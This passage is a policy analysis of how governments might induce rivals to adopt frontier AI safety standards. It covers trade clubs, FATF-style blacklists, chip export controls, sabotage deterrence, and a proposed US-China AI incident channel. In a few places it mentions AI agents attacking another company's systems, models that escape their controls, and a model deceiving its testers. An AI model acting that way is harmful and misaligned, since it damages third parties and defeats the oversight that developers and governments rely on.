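The EU cannot use its AI Act to pressure military programmes, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an army has no European sales to lose. The Act can apply to a free model if a company offers it in Europe as part of its business, but a developer without European revenue or property has little reason to fear a fine. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's chatbot blocked over privacy concerns, but Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it themselves.

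### Tariffs on those who stay out

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to deal with countries that benefit from other countries' emission cuts without making their own. Members would set a common minimum price on carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A uniform tariff is easier to administer than one based on each product's emissions and covers much more trade.

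Nordhaus modelled whether tariffs on non-members could hold a climate club together. Each of the model's 15 regions joined only if it gained by doing so. Without a tariff, no club with worthwhile emissions cuts lasted, because regions did better by leaving. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside.

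A simplified example shows why such small tariffs can work, and when they don't. Suppose a country's exports are worth 20% of its national income, joining would cost it 0.4% of that income, and its exporters would bear the whole of a 3% tariff. Staying out would cost the country 0.6% of its income if the club bought all its exports, but only 0.3% if the club bought half. The country therefore gains by joining only if the club buys more than two-thirds of its exports. Each new member enlarges the market covered by the tariff, so a club that starts large can grow quickly, while a small one may never attract anybody.

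A club for frontier AI could use the same method. Members might tax or exclude AI services from countries that have not adopted the standard, or put a tariff on all their goods. A modest standard, such as pre-release testing, resembles the low carbon price, and a tariff of a few per cent might be enough to induce countries to adopt it. A demand to halve the pace of development is more like the $100 carbon price, especially for a government that hopes to dominate its rivals permanently. Tariffs on all goods would also conflict with world trade rules, as Nordhaus acknowledged.

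The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalized non-members by restricting trade with them. From 1990, members could not import CFCs, the main chemicals covered, from non-members. In the early 1990s, members also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose customers for its appliances as well as its CFCs. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so its membership was large from the start.

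China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, because they objected to the cost. In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

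It is hard to tell how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from its trade limits, because its fund arrived at about the same time and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The United States also needed no threat to take part, since a 1988 estimate by its Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits of cutting CFCs at about $1.4 trillion, against costs of $21 billion, even if the country acted alone. Few governments believe they would benefit from restraining AI on their own.

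### Blacklists and bank rules

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and FATF later added standards against terrorist financing. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their rules, and a blacklist of more serious cases. FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists work because banks have to spend time and money checking payments linked to a listed country, and some would rather refuse the business.

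The lists can be expensive for the countries on them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income. In 2000 and 2001 FATF named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by October 2006 it had removed them all after they passed new laws and set up agencies to enforce them. This is good evidence that blacklisting leads countries to adopt a standard, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering.

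Brookings recommends both FATF and the Basel rules for banks as models for AI, because neither was voluntary in practice. Unlike FATF, the Basel Committee, which central banks founded in 1974, has no blacklist. After the 2008 financial crisis it agreed on Basel III, which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses, and left national regulators to apply it. A British bank complies because the British regulator can punish it, but nobody can punish a country whose regulator decides to do less.

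In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version of its banking rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty. American regulators proposed the last part of Basel III in 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and had still not adopted it two years later. The EU and Britain then delayed parts of their own versions, partly to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage. A Basel-style agreement on AI could help governments that already want a standard, but it could be delayed in the same way.

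A FATF-style list would instead rely on companies that developers need, such as cloud providers, insurers and payment firms. These companies would have to make extra checks on a listed developer or on customers from a listed country, and might find it simpler to refuse their business. This could work well against a start-up that rents its computers, but would do little to a government laboratory with its own data centres and budget. North Korea and Iran have spent many years on FATF's blacklist, which suggests that the threat stops working once a country is isolated.

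### Control over chips

The United States has its strongest hold over foreign developers through the supply of advanced chips, because its export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The rules already restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but until recently the companies could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

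The United States moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

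According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies above a total processing score of 12 million. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The limit also equals about 760 of the older H100s, which would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations at the speed assumed in the previous section. A company could try to train faster by renting slightly less than the limit at each of several sites, so the rule counts data centres together if a network lets them operate as one.

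Smuggling reduces the effect of all these controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. The low end is based on indictments and investigative reporting, and the higher figures allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain part of the gap.

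In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian technology company of sending restricted servers to China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the current administration has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that was once a major Nvidia customer. They have announced no charges against the company, which has said its business is lawful.

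Export controls can still hurt Chinese developers when some chips get through. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that smuggled processors sold in China for several times their retail price. If so, the controls greatly raise what Chinese developers pay for chips, though this effect weakens as China makes more of its own. Before the export controls, Nvidia held 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but these had many defects and went to many different developers, which made it hard to assemble enough for a frontier training run. American restrictions on chips give Chinese companies a stronger reason to switch to domestic ones, although restrictions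 on chipmaking equipment slow the switch. The United States may therefore have more to bargain with now than it will later.

The new rule also has legal weaknesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, but it now maintains that providing it to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority. Penalising a data centre that followed the old advice would be much like the wrongful penalties in the earlier table, and would give the company reason to distrust the rules even when it intends to obey them.

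The bigger problem for a safety standard is that export controls don't depend on how safely a developer behaves. They may slow a Chinese developer down, but they give it no reason to sign the EU code. If it signed in full, tested every model and kept its weights private, it would still need the same licence because its headquarters are in China.

The same is true of Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and reports criticism that the partnership is non-binding and unfocused. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect and resolved to set up working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The declaration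 sets no tests for AI models and no penalties for countries that stay out.

Members were not exempt from the chip rule, either. Singapore signed the declaration one day before the United States imposed a licence requirement on Singapore's chip imports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that two other signatories are affected: the United Arab Emirates faces new licence requirements, and chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for one of the easier routes through the rules. Washington may have had good reasons in each case, particularly where it suspected smuggling. But a partnership attracts few new members if joining makes so little difference to how its leader treats them.

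### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher form of pressure. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built AI that could dominate it, and that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A state that sought dominance should expect its rivals to infiltrate its laboratories, corrupt its training runs or disable its power supply, and ultimately to bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke each response and build data centres far from cities.

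Sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require the outsider's agreement. Suppose a state expects harm of 100 from a rival's dominance and 20 from retaliation for sabotage. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile whenever the state sees more than a 20% chance that the rival's project will lead to dominance. The threshold rises to 40% if sabotage works only half the time.

But nobody knows how to estimate that chance. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event, while AI capabilities improve gradually, with much of the progress happening inside laboratories. Governments may disagree about whether a training run is ordinary commercial work or a bid for dominance. Each would also have a reason to exaggerate its willingness to attack, which makes a misunderstanding more likely.

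Sabotage may not achieve much, either. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data centre would reduce its computing power but not necessarily eliminate the model.

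Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, have also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War each side held back because the other could retaliate after an attack, whereas this proposal requires each side to be ready to strike first, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that they are largely describing a danger that already exists, and that governments would be safer if they discussed it openly. That is a good argument for discussing red lines, but it doesn't show that the threats would be believable.

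Even a believable threat to sabotage or bomb data centres could deter only an obvious race for dominance, because no state will carry it out over a skipped test for biological risks. States that feared sabotage would also hide and fortify their data centres, making it harder for inspectors to check compliance with an agreement.

### When the largest powers stay out

The G7 founded FATF, and the United States and Europe backed the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, outsiders had much more to lose from exclusion than members did. In frontier AI, the United States opposes binding global rules and China has signed none of the Western texts. The UN scientific panel estimates that these two countries account for about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a club of all other countries would start with about 10%.

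Such a club would still have some leverage. Europe has hundreds of millions of customers, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But governments that used this leverage against Washington would risk their access to American technology and military protection. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Those countries could face American penalties if they joined a European-led club to avoid the club's own.

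FATF has also had trouble acting against a large country. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist the country, although Ukraine asked it to. FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China and India, which trade heavily with Russia.

China can also retaliate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes how the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then shelved their measures. Suppose the members of a club impose a penalty that makes an outsider lose 6 and themselves lose 2, and the outsider retaliates with measures that make them lose another 5. The members are now losing 7, more than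 the outsider. They might continue if they expected the outsider to give in soon, but it has good reason to wait.

A standard led by the United States, like the one proposed at Évian, would have far more power behind it. Washington could offer chips and models to countries that joined, and few of its allies would be able to refuse. That would solve much of the problem of recruiting smaller countries, but the United States would be judging its own developers, and China would be the main outsider.

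### Containment or conduct

Chinese officials say American measures are meant to hold back a competitor. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories "an exclusive small circle".

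These statements come from an interested party, but American sources support part of the charge. According to its text, the new chip rule will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the partnership as a coalition to compete with China. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, presented it as part of winning the AI race.

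On the other side, the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its rule on the grounds that advanced AI could help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media, even when a Chinese company uses them. At Pax Silica's launch, the State Department said the initiative wasn't meant to isolate any one country (VOA, 2026). The measures probably serve both purposes, and a Chinese developer can't escape them by satisfying the safety concern alone.

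Governments could tie penalties to conduct rather than membership. The Montreal Protocol let its members trade with a non-member that could show it was making the required cuts, so a country could avoid the trade bans without joining. A chip rule could work the same way. The bureau already decides on licences case by case, and it could promise approval to any developer that let an agreed examiner test its models and withheld the weights of those that failed. The same tests would have to apply to American developers, with a comparable loss for failing them, or the rule would be a disguised embargo.

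Rented computing would suit such a bargain better than chips. A developer that buys chips can keep using them after it breaks its promises, but a data centre can cut off a tenant the same day. The tenant could still keep any models it had already trained, so the examiner would have to test them during training as well as afterwards. The November rule restricts rented computing, so the United States could offer licences with safety conditions attached.

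To induce China to join by offering chips, the United States would have to give up some of its lead. Chips that it withholds to lengthen that lead, as Amodei recommends, can't also serve as a reward for Chinese compliance. If it offers enough computing power to make joining attractive, Chinese developers will advance faster, so the offer makes sense only if their compliance reduces the danger by more than the shorter lead increases it. This is more plausible for safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can test, than for a promise not to run secret projects.

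China would also have to believe that the offer would last. According to CNA, Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would tie access to the age of the chip rather than to anything Chinese developers do. A bill before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't really know whom it can talk to.

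## What rivals can agree on without a common standard

A government that refuses a common standard may still regulate its own developers. China controls public chatbots more tightly than American federal law does, although President Trump told an interviewer shortly before he travelled to Shenzhen in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails", as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. China's binding rules mostly concern forbidden content and deal less with the dangers that frontier standards address.

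Rivals that refuse to adopt a common standard can also make narrow agreements, for example to warn each other when a model causes serious damage, because neither has to accept the other's rules to do so.

### China's rules

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence because the regulator tests the model and companies normally wait for a filing number before they launch.

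A 2024 technical document, which has since become the basis of a national standard, describes the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The last limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But these results are of little use for judging whether a model could, for example, carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

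China's AI Safety Governance Framework is closer to Western frontier rules. Its first edition, in 2024, already listed loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties for ignoring its recommendations.

The regulator may be moving towards firmer requirements. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models, and protection against loss of control. They add that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

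The biggest difference from European law is that China's duties depend on whether a service reaches the public, while the EU's start from the computation used in training. China's 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company could train a very capable model and use it privately without filing anything. The rules also don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

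### America's rules

According to Lee and Hedlin, no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator.

Some US states require more. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in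 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

China has more power to keep a service from its public, while California requires companies to disclose more about dangers inside them. Neither China nor the United States is therefore the natural adopter of frontier standards or the outsider.

Developers can also go further than their governments require. Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, is working on a release framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into green ones that are safe to publish in full, yellow ones that need staged or hosted access while evaluators examine the weights, and red ones that the developer holds back for review. Lee and Hedlin call it a possible template. If American developers used similar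 categories, both countries could slow the most dangerous open releases without a common standard.

### From New York to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

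On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had set up a dialogue and the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese side confirmed in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that they had discussed AI. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News counts the meeting as the first round of the dialogue.

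Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed further dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and joint efforts to prevent its misuse.

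A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) included the agreement to create an incident channel. CBS News reports that both governments confirmed it on 26 September, along with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would share.

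On 10 November Bessent said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

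The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named AI as an area for cooperation, along with agriculture and energy. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor military decisions.

Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, UDN reports. The Chinese account contains no such statement, and reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" remain unconfirmed. Trump had attacked "globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit that week, so his remark to Fox News is weak evidence even of American policy.

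A day after the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a much narrower limit. A missile defence system that fires on its own would violate the first limit but might be acceptable under the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

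In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That earlier promise had firmer support because both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

| Subject | What both governments confirm | What only the American side claims | Is it operating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | They will discuss risks and benefits | They will exchange best practices for testing models before release | One round in September; UDN reports a second set for 27 November, with no confirmed result |
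| Incident channel | They agreed to create one | It will carry prompt alerts about serious incidents | No public sign of it by mid-November |
| Military crisis communications | They will speed up work on them | Nothing further | Still under discussion |
| Military use of AI | AI in general should stay under human control | Humans must take part in military decisions | No published text or monitoring |
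| Joint rules for AI | Nothing | Trump and Xi will work on sensible rules | No |

### What an incident channel needs

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Such a launch is easy to define, the government that orders it knows about it in advance, and the other side is likely to detect it. AI incidents are harder to define, and the United States and China have not said publicly which ones count. They usually begin inside a private company, which may not notice at once, so its government does not know about them in advance, and the other government is unlikely to detect them.

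Lee and Hedlin argue that the leading companies in both countries don't currently provide the information a channel would need. Suppose a company notices 80% of serious incidents and reports half of those to its government, which passes on 60% of the reports. The rival then learns of 24% of incidents. If a new law raised the company's reporting rate to 90%, the rival would learn of about 43%, with no change to the agreement between the governments. Each government could pass such a law without waiting for the other.

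The United States lacks a dependable way to get information from the companies to the federal government. California may forward the reports it receives to Washington but doesn't have to. CAISI, the American testing centre, would struggle to check many companies' reports for itself. Its annual budget is only $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

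The Chinese government has more authority over companies, but it has divided AI supervision among several bodies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within hours. This rule would cover a model that broke into a bank's network, but probably not one that deceived its testers without damaging a network.

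Lee and Hedlin recommend compulsory testing of frontier models in the United States, with an industry body or public agency choosing and paying the auditors. For China, they recommend connecting the regulator's authority with the specialists' knowledge. The White House accord may help companies notice more incidents. CNA reports that by 31 December the accord's signatories are to announce a process to ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. But the accord does not require companies to tell the government when they detect such an incident.

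Even an honest company may report late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but the company realised only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its own report. An alert that arrives a week late can't stop an attack, but a foreign victim could still learn from it that no government had ordered the attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, expects the channel to help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, and says it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first.

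Governments may also hold back an alert because it is embarrassing and may reveal what their developers' models can do. If a government rates the harm from sending an alert at 5 and the harm from a misunderstanding at 100, it gains by sending the alert only when doing so lowers the chance of a misunderstanding by more than 5 percentage points. An alert about harm to a foreign power grid would probably meet that condition, but one about a near miss inside a laboratory would not, even though researchers in both countries could learn from the near miss.

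A hotline also requires the other side to answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that an AI hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

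### Choosing subjects for cooperation

Rivals can judge a subject by asking whether working on it together would reduce a danger to both without giving the other side useful capabilities or secrets. The 2025 paper on where rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety also warns that cooperation may create opportunities for harm. For example, a partner could hide a flaw in shared software. The paper finds that shared protocols and verification research may be suitable subjects.

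The Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities, suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety. Researchers from the United States, China and other countries drew up the first edition in 2025, and a new one followed in 2026. The 2025 edition gives the example of aircraft makers, which share safety information although they compete for sales. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, unlike crash reports, some AI safety research could help a rival build a weapon.

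Rivals can agree to share incident alerts if the alerts are short. A government can say which systems a model is attacking, how to block the attack and that nobody ordered it, without revealing much about the model. A full account of how the model escaped its controls would be more useful to researchers, but it could also help someone repeat the attack.

Whether rivals can safely share testing methods depends on what they exchange. Both sides would benefit from knowing how many attempts to give a model, how to report uncertainty and how to detect whether the model recognises a test. But a technique for getting the best performance out of a model can help a rival use its own models better, and test questions about pathogens reveal what the examiner knows. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s over electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American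 officials described the idea publicly, hoping the Soviet Union would install locks too, but did not publish the designs.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggests the related subject of what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could compare their requirements without exchanging any dangerous test questions. If each then wrote the same steps into its own rules, they would get much of the benefit of a common standard, and Washington could keep rejecting global regulation. Each would still have to find out whether the other enforced them.

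Verification research is a good candidate for joint work because neither side would trust equipment that the other had designed alone. Chinese and Western researchers have already worked together on the Safe AI Forum's report about checking each other's claims. Joint research is also easier to begin because it commits neither government to accepting inspections. The main danger is that a method for defeating a tamper-proof enclosure could help someone steal a model, so the researchers would have to restrict access to some results.

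Joint evaluations are harder, because testers need access to models. The United States would also have to concede more than China at present, since its strongest models are closed while the weights of many leading Chinese ones are public. The two countries could begin with one open-weight model from each, run the same harmless tests on both and compare the results. This would show whether their testers reach the same conclusions, but it would give no assurance about models that either country keeps private.

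### What sceptics expect from the talks

Sceptics suspect that governments will use talks to buy time. A country that is behind could use them to delay its rival's restrictions, and a government that doesn't want to regulate its own companies could cite them as a reason to wait. The chip restrictions show little sign of such a delay, since the United States tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. There is more evidence that talks can accompany a reluctance to regulate, since Trump agreed to the dialogue but refused to negotiate limits on AI. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system would do little to reduce competition and that the arrangement left out private companies.

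Talks can also give both governments an unearned reputation for responsibility. The leaders can say that humans must control AI without changing what any developer or army does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make faster decisions, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI's recommendations. Under Bessent's wording, an officer who approved every recommendation within seconds might still count as a human involved in the decision.

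Sceptics can also point to the choice of negotiators. Bessent and He are economic officials, and UDN reports that the two sides were preparing the November round as part of their trade consultations. Either government could therefore offer or withhold cooperation on AI to win concessions in a tariff dispute. Relations were already tense because on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless.

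A channel could do harm if it made governments less careful. Suppose there are four serious incidents a year, each with a 5% chance of causing a dangerous misunderstanding. The chance of at least one misunderstanding in a year is then about 19%. If the channel halves the chance for each incident, but the two governments relax their precautions and incidents double, the yearly chance is still about 18%.

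The lack of a common standard is not a good reason for Washington and Beijing to refuse to talk, provided that neither government gives up stronger measures in return. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who have already agreed on terms and met their counterparts are more likely to recognise an honest warning.

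Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If their governments named the offices responsible for the channel and exchanged a test alert, sceptics would have better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.
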